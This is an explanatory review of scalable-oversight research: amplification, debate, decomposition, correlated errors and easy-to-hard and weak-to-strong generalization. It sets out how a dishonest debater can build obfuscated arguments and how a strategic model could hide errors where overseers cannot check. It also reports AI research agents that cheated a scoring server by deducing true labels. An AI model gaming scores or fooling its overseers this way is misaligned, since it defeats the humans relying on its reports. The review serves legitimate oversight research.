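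Good average accuracy can hide mistakes in rare cases. Very few random 20-digit sums have a carry that runs through every column. Lee and colleagues built a test with such sums for networks that had trained on their own answers of up to 19 digits. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect with reversed digits, but in ordinary notation it fell to 80% on the longest carries. Such mistakes matter to an overseer who relies on X's answers if the harder questions happen to lead to those rare cases.

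Networks could take larger steps as training went on, and a faster schedule reached 10 × 10 multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. But the researchers chose those steps for addition and copying by measuring accuracy against true answers, and a supervisor without ground truth would have to estimate accuracy another way. They also note that real tasks rarely have an exact measure of difficulty to schedule by. Outside arithmetic, *ReSAIL* (2026) finds that repeated self-distillation doesn't guarantee continued improvement in language-model agents either.

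### What changes when someone can check the answers

Self-improvement works best where checking is cheap, as in code and mathematics, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyse this easier case. A verifier marks each of the model's answers right or wrong, and the model trains only on the right ones. If the model now answers a share x of questions correctly and each round uses n questions, then with high probability its share after the next round is at least roughly

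1 − γ − K / √(n·x).

Here γ is the small share of questions that are unusually hard for the model, and K is a constant that grows with the number of different models training could produce. The product n·x is roughly the number of correct answers the model learns from, so a better model has more of them in the next round.

For example, with the invented values γ = 0 and K/√n = 0.2, a model that starts at 50% is guaranteed to reach at least 72% after one round, 76% after two and 77% after three, where the guarantee levels off. A model that starts at 4% has a guarantee of zero, because it produces too few correct answers to learn from. More questions per round would lower the starting point a model needs and raise the level at which the guarantee stops improving.

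Experiments on shortest-path problems followed this pattern. Liu and colleagues trained a language model with about a billion parameters on problem sets where it initially scored between 6% and 78%. The model improved on moderately hard sets, but its accuracy became unstable and sometimes collapsed on the hardest ones, and it drifted downwards on very easy ones. They saw similar effects on grade-school word problems with a larger model, Qwen3-8B. With 2,400 questions per round, its accuracy rose from 27.5% to 30.7% over three rounds, but with 600 it fell to 23.5%, even though every answer it trained on was correct.

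Moving from easy to hard problems helped most when difficulty rose in moderate steps. On shortest paths, this curriculum usually beat a fixed mixture only when each round had more than about 2,000 to 3,000 questions. The theory helps explain why a loop can stall when its next problems are too hard, which may well apply to amplification. But it assumes verified rewards, so wrong answers never enter the training data and can't set off the kind of error avalanche that Lee and colleagues saw. A supervisor with such a verifier for economic policy would need amplification much less.

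### When the overseer makes mistakes

In amplification, errors can also come from the overseer. The 2018 experiments used a flawless program in place of a human overseer, and in 2019 Richard Möhn set out to study what happens when the overseer makes mistakes. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan to make the 2018 system's overseer fail some of the time and measure when amplification raises or lowers the failure rate. Möhn wanted to know whether the method always needs an extra step, such as voting, to make answers more reliable. He also planned to adapt the system to reinforcement learning.

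Möhn got as far as some small experiments, reported in *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*. The small scale made the code easy to understand and fix, but by his own account the experiments didn't yield many insights. Most of the results either confirmed how he thought the code worked or were useless because of his own mistakes and misunderstandings. One encouraging result was that X became more reliable than the combination of H′ and X that supplied its labels.

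In the 2018 experiments, X had always been slightly less accurate than the combined system it imitated. Averaging could explain the difference. If an overseer makes occasional, scattered mistakes, training can smooth them out, so X can become more accurate than its labels. A flawless overseer makes no mistakes to smooth out, so X can only add errors of its own. However, this is a single result from a tiny model on easy tasks, and it doesn't show what would happen if the overseer kept making the same mistake.

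The project ended in early 2020. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Möhn explains that his funding from Paul Christiano had run out, his results weren't obviously good enough to renew it, and two other funders had turned him down. His experiment report covers only supervised learning. With reinforcement learning, an overseer's mistakes could do more damage, because training would reward X for any wrong answer the overseer reliably approved.

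## What does realistic oversight demand that algorithmic tasks leave out?

In permutation powering, an exact rule defines what the overseer should do, so it is easy to say what counts as a mistake. Most questions that call for scalable oversight have no such rule. A person has to decide what to ask and how to interpret answers that may be uncertain or slanted.

### Comparing two transit systems

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues consider the realistic question of which of two designs for a public transit system is better. An AI could learn to imitate human judgements of such designs, but those judgements may be far from the best possible. It could also learn from how transit systems turn out, but each new data point would take ten years. They therefore suggest decomposing the question, as in their toy task of wildcard search.

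The answer to the wildcard question `0**1*0` is the sum of f over the eight strings that match the pattern. Replacing the first star with 0 or 1 gives `00*1*0` and `01*1*0`, which match four of the eight strings each, with no overlap. Splitting any pattern at a star likewise covers every matching string exactly once.

For the transit question, a person has to propose the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues start with three: which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. The question of usefulness leads to others about particular routes and groups of users, likely demand, delays and waiting times. The question of cost leads to others about construction, maintenance, disruption and effects on the landscape. The list is sensible, but nobody can prove it is complete, and its parts overlap. Cost has its own branch but also appears under usefulness,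 among the things that may matter to each group of users, so an overseer who didn't notice could count it twice.

Realistic oversight also involves forecasts and value judgments, which the algorithmic task leaves out. Each half of the wildcard pattern has exactly one correct sum, a whole number from −4 to 4, and two more rounds of splitting reduce it to facts that H, the overseer, can look up. Some transit subquestions are also factual, such as how many people use the current system. But future demand has to be forecast, and a good answer would include a range. Another subquestion is how much people care about the future compared with the present, and two well-informed citizens could disagree about that without either making a mistake.

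The last step is to combine the answers. If the two halves of the pattern sum to 1 and −2, the whole sums to −1. For the transit system, the overseer has to weigh a faster journey against years of construction and decide which risks the city should accept. Christiano and colleagues call these value judgements, and hope that X, the model in training, will learn them along with everything else and eventually help the overseer make them.

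They also point out that if there were an outside measure of quality, no person would need to propose the decomposition, because an AI could search for whatever predicted the measure best. In wildcard search, the right total exists before anyone splits the pattern, so a bad split would show up as a wrong total. In the transit example, the decomposition helps define what "better" means, so a bad one gives a different verdict and there is no correct verdict to compare it with.

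Christiano and colleagues don't think this rules the method out, since they require only that the subanswers help at all. If ten copies of X working together do 10% better than one copy, X has something to learn from. Gains of that size would multiply to almost sevenfold over twenty rounds, if they continued. This is a modest requirement, and a thoughtful overseer would probably meet it on many questions. But nobody can measure a 10% improvement in judging transit designs, whereas researchers can measure whether each round helped on a toy task. A confident but mistaken subanswer, such as a wrong demand forecast, could also leave the overseer worse off than a snap judgement would have.

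### Subquestions that still need judgement

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that decomposition removes the hard judgements. They consider plans in which AI agents research whether the next, more capable AI is safe. This research ends in an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming, meaning not pursuing a hidden objective.

They place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Proving a theorem is crisp, because experts reliably agree on whether a proof is correct. Experts may disagree on fuzzy tasks, though many of these are still easy to supervise. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they couldn't explain how. For fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, where people's judgement is systematically wrong, they give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed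 carried light. Polling more physicists in 1880 would not have corrected the mistake, because they shared the same belief. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

Splitting a hard-to-supervise task can produce subtasks that are also hard to supervise. For example, someone assessing whether a new model is scheming has to decide how relevant an experiment on a different model is. This question is smaller than the original, but experts could still disagree about it, and a wrong answer could invalidate every assessment that cites the experiment. According to Bowkis and colleagues, current oversight methods, including iterated amplification and debate, assume that a single person can give a clear and correct judgement on each subtask.

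Decomposition can help if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but even that may not be enough when the verdict depends on every piece. Suppose a judge would be right about the whole question 80% of the time, and is right about each of four pieces 90% of the time. If the verdict needs all four judgements to be right and the errors are independent, it will be right only about 66% of the time. To match the original 80%, the judge would need to be right about 95% of the time on each piece. When pieces back each other up, the verdict can survive a mistake on one of them, so a lot depends on how the argument fits together.

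Jacob Pfau, one of the paper's co-authors, adds that overseers can't isolate the parts that need judgement and check only those. A model writing new research code makes dozens of small judgement calls, such as how to structure the code, what to plot and which patterns seem worth mentioning. In the 2018 toy tasks, by contrast, every step was a lookup, a call to X or a fixed operation on the results.

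Science often recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this works well in physics and less well in psychology, but that relying on it in AI safety is dangerous because people might discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after deploying a harmful model. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the same institute, suggests that a task may be fuzzy partly because its outcomes don't provide safe feedback. The transit example is less extreme because its feedback is fairly safe, although it takes a decade to arrive.

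### Ten reports that share an assumption

Even if people could judge every piece correctly, they would still have to combine uncertain answers. Suppose an overseer has ten reports that all reach the same conclusion, and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that all ten reports rely on one assumption, which is false one time in twenty, and that every report is wrong when it is false. Each report can still have a one in ten chance of being wrong, so someone reviewing them one at a time would notice no difference. But the chance that all ten are wrong is now at least one in twenty, or at least 500 million times higher than if the reports were independent. Adding an eleventh report that shares the assumption can't bring that chance below one in twenty, although an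 independent one would cut it by a factor of ten.

Bowkis and colleagues use a similar example, in which ten papers all assume a particular theory of how AI agents behave. They attribute shared errors to agents having the same weights and training data, human reviewers having the same biases, and research projects using the same methods. Some of these links are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique, but a reviewer can miss others even after comparing every pair of papers. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, there are three facts to record: the first result, the second result, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

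Wildcard search doesn't have this problem, because if both half-sums are right, their total is right, regardless of how one depends on the other. X can make related mistakes on both halves, but correcting those subanswers corrects the total. With the reports, every stated error rate can be accurate and the overall estimate can still be badly wrong, because none of the reports shows how they depend on each other.

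An overseer could ask about the dependence directly. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a debate rule for a simple case where a debater knows that one of two claims must be false but not which one. Giving each claim a 50% chance would suggest that both might be true, so the rule has the debater give the probability of the second claim assuming the first is true, which here is zero. This works when the debater knows how the claims are linked, but the dangerous links are the ones nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols don't handle correlated uncertainty well enough for safety assessments. They also consider having an agent select a few key papers, which would make the links easier to trace, but people would then have to trust the agent's selection.

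Christiano and colleagues reply more generally to doubts about decomposition by pointing out that human organizations often do much better than individuals. They expect copies of X to be easier to coordinate than people. The copies can work one after another on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, and they are trained only to solve the problem in front of them, so there are no internal politics to manage. The success of organizations is probably the best evidence that people can usefully split up real questions without an exact rule. Transit authorities, for example, plan systems that no employee could plan alone.

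But organizations have two advantages that copies of one model may lack. Pfau argues that science is trustworthy largely because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize each other, and that closely related models would lose this protection. Organizations also get outside feedback, as when a transit authority finds out that nobody rides a new line. Their record is therefore stronger evidence that people can decompose important questions than it is support for training a model on the results with no outside check.

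### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

So far, everyone involved has been trying to get the answer right, but in a debate, one side may be defending a wrong answer. Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. Such arguments are very hard to counter, and they call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

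Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A debater who wants to deny that it has prime factors picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because the honest debater could probably explain to the judge why factoring is so hard.

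They also give a general recipe. Suppose F is false and a debater wants to defend it. The debater chooses a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together they imply F. Exactly one of them is false, but to know which, the opponent would have to know whether A is true. The debater can then defend claim 1 by choosing another uncertain statement, B, and making two further claims:

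1. If B is true, then A is true.
2. If the previous claim holds, then A is true.

If A is true, both of these are true. If A is false, only the first is false when B is true, and only the second is false when B is false. Claim 2 of the original pair splits in the same way, so the argument now has four claims, exactly one of which is false. After ten levels it has 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. A judge who checked one claim at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding the error.

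An honest debater who cannot locate the flaw in a long argument can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and the two situations look almost identical to the judge. Sound arguments in the physics debates were also long. One had reached about 30 steps when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) states the problem formally as a dishonest debater being able to produce, in polynomial time, an argument that an honest one would need exponential time to refute.

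Iterated amplification has an equivalent problem, described in a reply under Barnes and Christiano's post. An overseer may choose a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer, and there may be no way to tell the resulting tree from a sound one without unpacking all of it. The 2018 tasks avoided this because the researchers chose decompositions in which the model could learn to answer every subquestion. Wildcard search is fragile, since one wrong value changes the total, but this does no harm when a pattern covers at most 64 strings and a short program can find the error.

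Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many of them. They believe many important decisions have no such argument behind them. Experts often know things from long experience with similar cases, and may be justified in being 90% confident without being able to write out steps a layperson could check. This is a more serious objection to decomposition than the messiness of the transit example, because a better list of subquestions wouldn't resolve it.

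*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has since made "robust enough" precise. In its protocol, one debater splits a claim into subclaims, and the other only estimates how likely each one is to be true. The first debater then has to identify a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither can find the flaw, the estimator wins, so the first debater gains nothing by obfuscating. However, the protocol also rejects correct arguments whose conclusions change with small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims.

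*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a topic are correct and support it, and one debater says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must have been misdescribed. The opponent can pick a paper at random from the supposed two thirds and has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of exposing a lie. If the debater instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one false report could be decisive, and the opponent might have to check all 50. Under the protocol, if the opponent objects that such a claim is too sensitive, the debater who made it loses.

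Repeated sampling saves more work when subclaims split into further subclaims. With 99 papers at each of three levels, the full tree has 970,299 endpoints. The opponent has at least a (1/4)<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a lie in one run, so a few hundred runs would almost certainly catch it. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

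These results answer the obfuscation problem for robust arguments, but they assume that everyone agrees before the debate on a simple rule for combining the subclaims. Under a majority rule, ten papers that share an assumption count as much as ten independent ones. Much of the difficulty of the transit question is in finding the right rule.

### Models that answer strategically

A small network trained on a toy task has no goal that it could advance by giving a wrong answer. In the 2018 experiments, X also had no way to distinguish the answers that the overseer, H, could check from those H couldn't. Its input contained nothing about H, and H's subquestions looked the same as any other question in the pool. A network that starts with random weights and trains only to predict where a permutation sends an item can't learn that an overseer exists.

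Suppose an overseer can check the answers to only one question in ten. If a model makes errors on 1% of all questions and they are scattered, about 1% of the checked answers will be wrong too, and the overseer gets a fair estimate of the model's reliability. A strategic model could have the same overall error rate but make all its errors on questions the overseer can't check. The overseer would then find no errors, however many answers it checked.

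Researchers could replace X with a program that lies about certain powers of a permutation and see how far the resulting errors spread. But they would have chosen the lies, so the test would cover only the strategies they had thought of. Many toy tests don't include even lies chosen by researchers. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests a protocol on majority votes over partial views of handwritten digits. It describes the experiment as a proof of concept, not a realistic oversight benchmark, and notes that the views were random, whereas debaters in an earlier experiment had picked them to win.

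Even a network with no aim can learn to exploit an overseer's biases if training rewards approval, and human overseers have biases. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of talks, Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge. Researchers could write a bias into a toy overseer and see whether a network learns to exploit it, but they would have to guess which biases real judges have.

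## Do language models trained on easy problems solve hard ones?

Because people judge hard questions unreliably, developers could train a model only on problems that people can label correctly and hope that what it learns carries over to problems nobody can label. Easy-to-hard generalization means correct performance on harder problems after training only on easier ones, whatever makes them harder. Length generalization is the case where harder means longer. Unlike iterated amplification, which makes new labels as the problems get harder, this approach has no labels for the hard problems, so it works only if the model generalizes from the easy ones.

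### What counts as hard

Size is the simplest measure of difficulty, and training language models on small problems sometimes improves their performance on larger ones too. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on graph problems with at most 14 points and links in total also improved on larger graphs, except when they were trained with plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers.

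Most questions have no size by which to measure their difficulty. Researchers can instead use human judgments, such as a question's school grade or an expert's rating, or count how many language models get the question wrong. These two measures often differ on which questions are hard, which causes part of the dispute over easy-to-hard generalization.

### Encouraging results in 2024

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, worked mainly with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They gave it either easy or hard examples, up to ten in the prompt or 160 in further training, and tested it only on hard questions. The questions covered school and college science, general knowledge and grade-school mathematics. Their measure is

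supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none),

where each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after seeing easy examples, hard examples or none. If accuracy is 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones (invented numbers), easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

In most tests, easy examples recovered between 70% and 100%. The figure fell as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Easy examples could even work better than hard ones when the hard ones had more labelling mistakes, for instance when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

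In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) started from the hypothesis that judging a solution is easier than producing one. They used MATH, a set of competition problems that people had sorted into five difficulty levels, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. They trained a reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, on labelled solutions to the easy problems. They then used the reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on problems from every level, without giving it the answers to the hard ones.

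| Source of the example solutions | Levels tested | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 1–3 | 28.2% | 45.4% |
| PRM800K | 4–5 | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath | 1–3 | 44.1% | 53.8% |
| MetaMath | 4–5 | 14.9% | 16.0% |

Most of the improvement was on easy problems. The test had roughly 270 hard problems, so a gain of 2.7 points on them is about seven more correct answers. The reward model was more useful for choosing among many attempts at the same problem, and its advantage over a simple majority vote was larger on harder problems. A similar model trained only on introductory programming exercises also helped with harder ones. When it chose the best of 16 attempts, 10.7% of interview-level problems were solved completely, compared with 3.3% for a single attempt. Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators carry over to hard problems better than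 generators do.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used a finer measure of difficulty in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* and got less encouraging results. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each question a difficulty β and each test-taker an ability θ, chosen to best explain who answered which questions correctly. The chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ−β)</sup>), so a test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance.

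Kordi and colleagues used language models as test-takers, drawing on a public leaderboard for the answers of more than 4,300 models on each of six benchmarks: ARC (school science), GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge), BBH (assorted reasoning puzzles) and MuSR (long stories such as murder mysteries). They ranked the questions in each benchmark by difficulty and split them into ten equal bins. The ranking was robust, since a random quarter of the models gave almost exactly the same order, and newer models whose answers were not used to produce it also did worse on the harder bins.

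They then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and measured how each model's accuracy changed on the other nine bins. The gains were largest in neighbouring bins. The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, whether the test questions were harder or easier than the training questions, and when the gap was wide, the models sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning.

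Kordi and colleagues plot the change for each pair of bins instead of averaging, and the size of the change depends heavily on the benchmark. A model trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro did well on nearby bins, but its performance fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty scale upwards. On BBH, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easy ones. On ARC, training on any bin had almost no effect on the others. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer, but the Llama models showed none for most bins.

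### Do these studies conflict?

Kordi and colleagues think earlier work overestimated easy-to-hard generalization because it relied on human ratings of difficulty, which poorly match how hard questions are for models. In GSM8K, the correlation between the number of reasoning steps and difficulty for models is 0.49 (1 would mean the same order), but in MATH it is −0.08. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It is in the hardest tenth for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. A postgraduate question about depositing thin films is in the easiest tenth.

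If people choose the easy examples, some of them will be hard for the model, so the difference in difficulty between the easy and hard examples is smaller for the model than it looks. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also measured difficulty by how badly smaller models predicted the answers, and easy examples still worked well. But they compared the easiest 30% of questions with the hardest 30%, a coarser split than ten bins.

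The studies also define success differently. Suppose hard examples raise accuracy by one point and easy examples do the same. By Hase and colleagues' measure, easy examples have recovered 100% of the gap, while a plot of changes in accuracy shows almost no transfer. That may be what happened on ARC, which appears in both studies. Kordi and colleagues started from models already trained to follow instructions, so a few more examples could improve them less than they could improve the base version of Llama 2.

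The comparison with Sun and colleagues is even less direct. Kordi and colleagues' MATH questions were all from level 5, so even their easiest bin would have counted as hard in the 2024 study. They also tested only supervised fine-tuning, and results with reinforcement learning are mixed. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports gains of up to 12.1% in mathematics from a small amount of labelled data, all of it easy. *POPE* (2026) reports that adding 1,000 easy problems to 256 hard ones severely reduced performance on the hard ones. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that models trained on only very easy or only very hard mathematics generally do worse than models trained on a mixture.

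So the studies mostly measured different gaps between training and test difficulty, and they agree that models transfer worse across wide gaps than narrow ones. How hard a problem is for people determines whether an overseer has a label for it, but transfer seems to depend more on how hard the problem is for the model. If these two kinds of difficulty are only weakly related, that helps the overseer, because the problems people find easy will include many that are hard for the model. Every question in these experiments had a known answer, so it is unknown whether this holds for problems that no person can solve.

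### Misleading features

Benchmarks may also make the carry-over from easy problems to hard ones look easier than it would be in practice. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tests methods for getting correct answers out of a language model without labels for the task itself. One method trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. The hope is that the probe learns to detect truth in general, and so also recognizes correct solutions to word problems.

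The researchers added distractions to the harder tasks. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. On political statements, most methods tracked whether a statement leaned left or right even when the question was whether it was true. Their predictions were also about as confident on political opinion as on mathematics.

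The easy-trained probe had one good result, in a test on computer commands. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it ranked safe sequences above malicious ones 87% of the time, while methods trained on unlabelled and almost entirely safe examples stayed below 75%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe did so only 67% of the time. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed in real use, because nobody would have the answers that reveal them. An algorithmic toy task would not reveal this problem either, because a list of links between points has no political leaning for a network to pick up by mistake.

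### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The experiments so far assume an overseer whose labels are right but cover only easy problems. An overseer could also label everything and get many of the hard problems wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case at OpenAI, using a small model in place of the human. They fine-tuned the small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. Weak-to-strong generalization means that the larger model, the student, ends up more accurate than its supervisor. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the student on true labels. Their measure is

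performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on true labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the copy trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap, a score of 0.5.

A GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language benchmarks. On chess puzzles, the student recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, but over 40% from some supervisors closer to its own size. The worst results were on predicting which of several ChatGPT replies people prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%. That task is the closest to real oversight, because developers use such predictions to train their models.

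A student model can outperform the teacher whose answers it copies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes this to differences in what the two models know. The student also has a limited number of examples, and a small model's mistakes can be hard to imitate. With unlimited examples, the student should reproduce every mistake and do no better than the teacher. Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of their teachers' errors, but larger students copied fewer.

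They reduced the copying by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when these contradict the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Human supervisors may be harder to surpass, because future models trained on enormous amounts of human writing may predict human mistakes very well, and a student that can predict its supervisor's mistakes can easily learn to repeat them.

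### AI agents that optimized the measure

Performance gap recovered is a single number, so software can search for ways to raise it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this job to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments, shared findings and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. On a task of predicting which chat replies people prefer, two researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods, while the agents reached 0.97 after five days at a cost of about $18,000.

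The researchers then tried two of the methods on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The code score was about twice what the researchers' own tuning had achieved. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied on what the student could already do without training, which was much less for code.

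A test on a far larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, failed: with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested at that scale. They suspect their own set-up caused the failure, because they had asked the model only for a one-word choice between two replies and its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. So far there is no evidence that these methods work on large models, though one failed attempt doesn't settle the question.

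The 0.97 should be treated with some caution, because the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked to a server that held the true answers, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Some cheated outright. One ignored the supervisor and picked the most common answer to a mathematics problem, because that answer was usually right. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, or changed one prediction at a time and worked out the true label from the score. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

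A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and when they optimized only one, the gains didn't carry over. The benchmarks had reliable scoring and the project did not use weak supervision, so its results are better evidence about how to search for methods than about weak supervisors.

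### Eliciting a skill or teaching it

Ten third-grade science questions can't teach a model college physics. If they improve its answers to college questions, the model must have already learned most of the physics in pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text. The examples elicit the skill, meaning that they get the model to use what it learned earlier. Hase and colleagues interpret their results this way. They add that the examples did more than show the model the answer format, since trivially simple questions in the same format had a different effect.

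The small networks that researchers trained from scratch on algorithmic tasks had no such knowledge. So if such a network fails on longer sums, that is weak evidence that a language model will fail on harder physics, and its success would be weak evidence about language models too.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how much pretraining matters. As students, they used hundreds of snapshots of two families of open language models at different stages of pretraining. Early snapshots did not outperform their supervisors. The ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on.

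They also offer a mathematical explanation. In their simplified model, learning a concept means finding the right direction in a space with d dimensions. A random starting direction overlaps with the right one by only about 1/√d, or 0.001 when d is a million. For sufficiently hard concepts, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d, this overlap is too small to stand out from the noise in training, and the model learns essentially nothing even from true labels. Pretraining gives the model a starting direction with a much larger overlap. Imperfect labels can then move it closer to the right direction until the supervisor's bias stops further progress.

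Elicitation can't produce a skill or preference that the model doesn't already have. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested this with an invented preference for poems containing the word "sun". Asked without labels which of two poems was better, the model matched this preference no more often than chance, because its idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) defines a hard problem as one that a model gets wrong in all 64 attempts, and reports that training directly on such problems brings little or no improvement, since there is almost never a correct attempt to reward.

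This matters most for questions beyond human ability. People have already answered the hard questions in these benchmarks, often in text that the models read during pretraining. Burns and colleagues suspect this makes their results too optimistic, because a skill that no human text demonstrates may be harder to elicit. In one experiment without that advantage, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models pretrained on unlabeled images, and these models still became much more accurate than AlexNet. Familiar text therefore can't explain the whole effect, but the experiment didn't test a skill beyond human ability, since people can recognize what is in a photograph.

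## Have toy results for oversight methods held up with language models and people?

In 2018, the first amplification experiments used problems that a short program could solve, and the first debate experiment used pictures of single handwritten digits. Researchers have since tried both ideas on novels, film reviews, short stories and programming problems, with people and language models in roles that programs had filled. None of these later studies ran the whole amplification loop, but several tested the part most in doubt, whether a hard task can still be split usefully without an exact rule for doing so.

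### Summarizing a novel in pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, but GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so a fixed program cut each book into short sections. The model summarized each section, then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until it had a single summary.

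People supervised each kind of step by writing example summaries and comparing pairs of the model's summaries. A reward model trained on these comparisons then provided the reward for reinforcement learning. People judged each summary only against the text the model was given, which above the lowest level was a set of shorter summaries, so they didn't have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that having people read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per training example.

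This removed two of the 2018 simplifications, since people took the program's place and the model learned from a reward as well as by copying. But the method was simpler in other ways. No network had to learn how to split the task, because cutting a text into sections takes no judgement. The researchers also left out distillation, so the finished system works through the whole tree of summaries for every book. Summarising a book in a single call would have required a model that could read an entire novel at once.

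The test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two people read each book, each wrote a summary, and they rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. On average, though, its summaries were clearly worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

The full-book summaries also scored well below the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from level to level. Ratings of single steps couldn't reveal this accumulation, because a summary can be faithful to shorter summaries that are themselves wrong.

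Training on the higher levels brought little improvement. A model trained only on the opening of each book (the first 10 to 13 sections and the summary that combines them) did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level. This is an encouraging sign of generalization, since the model was never trained on the higher levels. But amplification relies on training at each level to make the next one possible, and the last of the largest models trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it.

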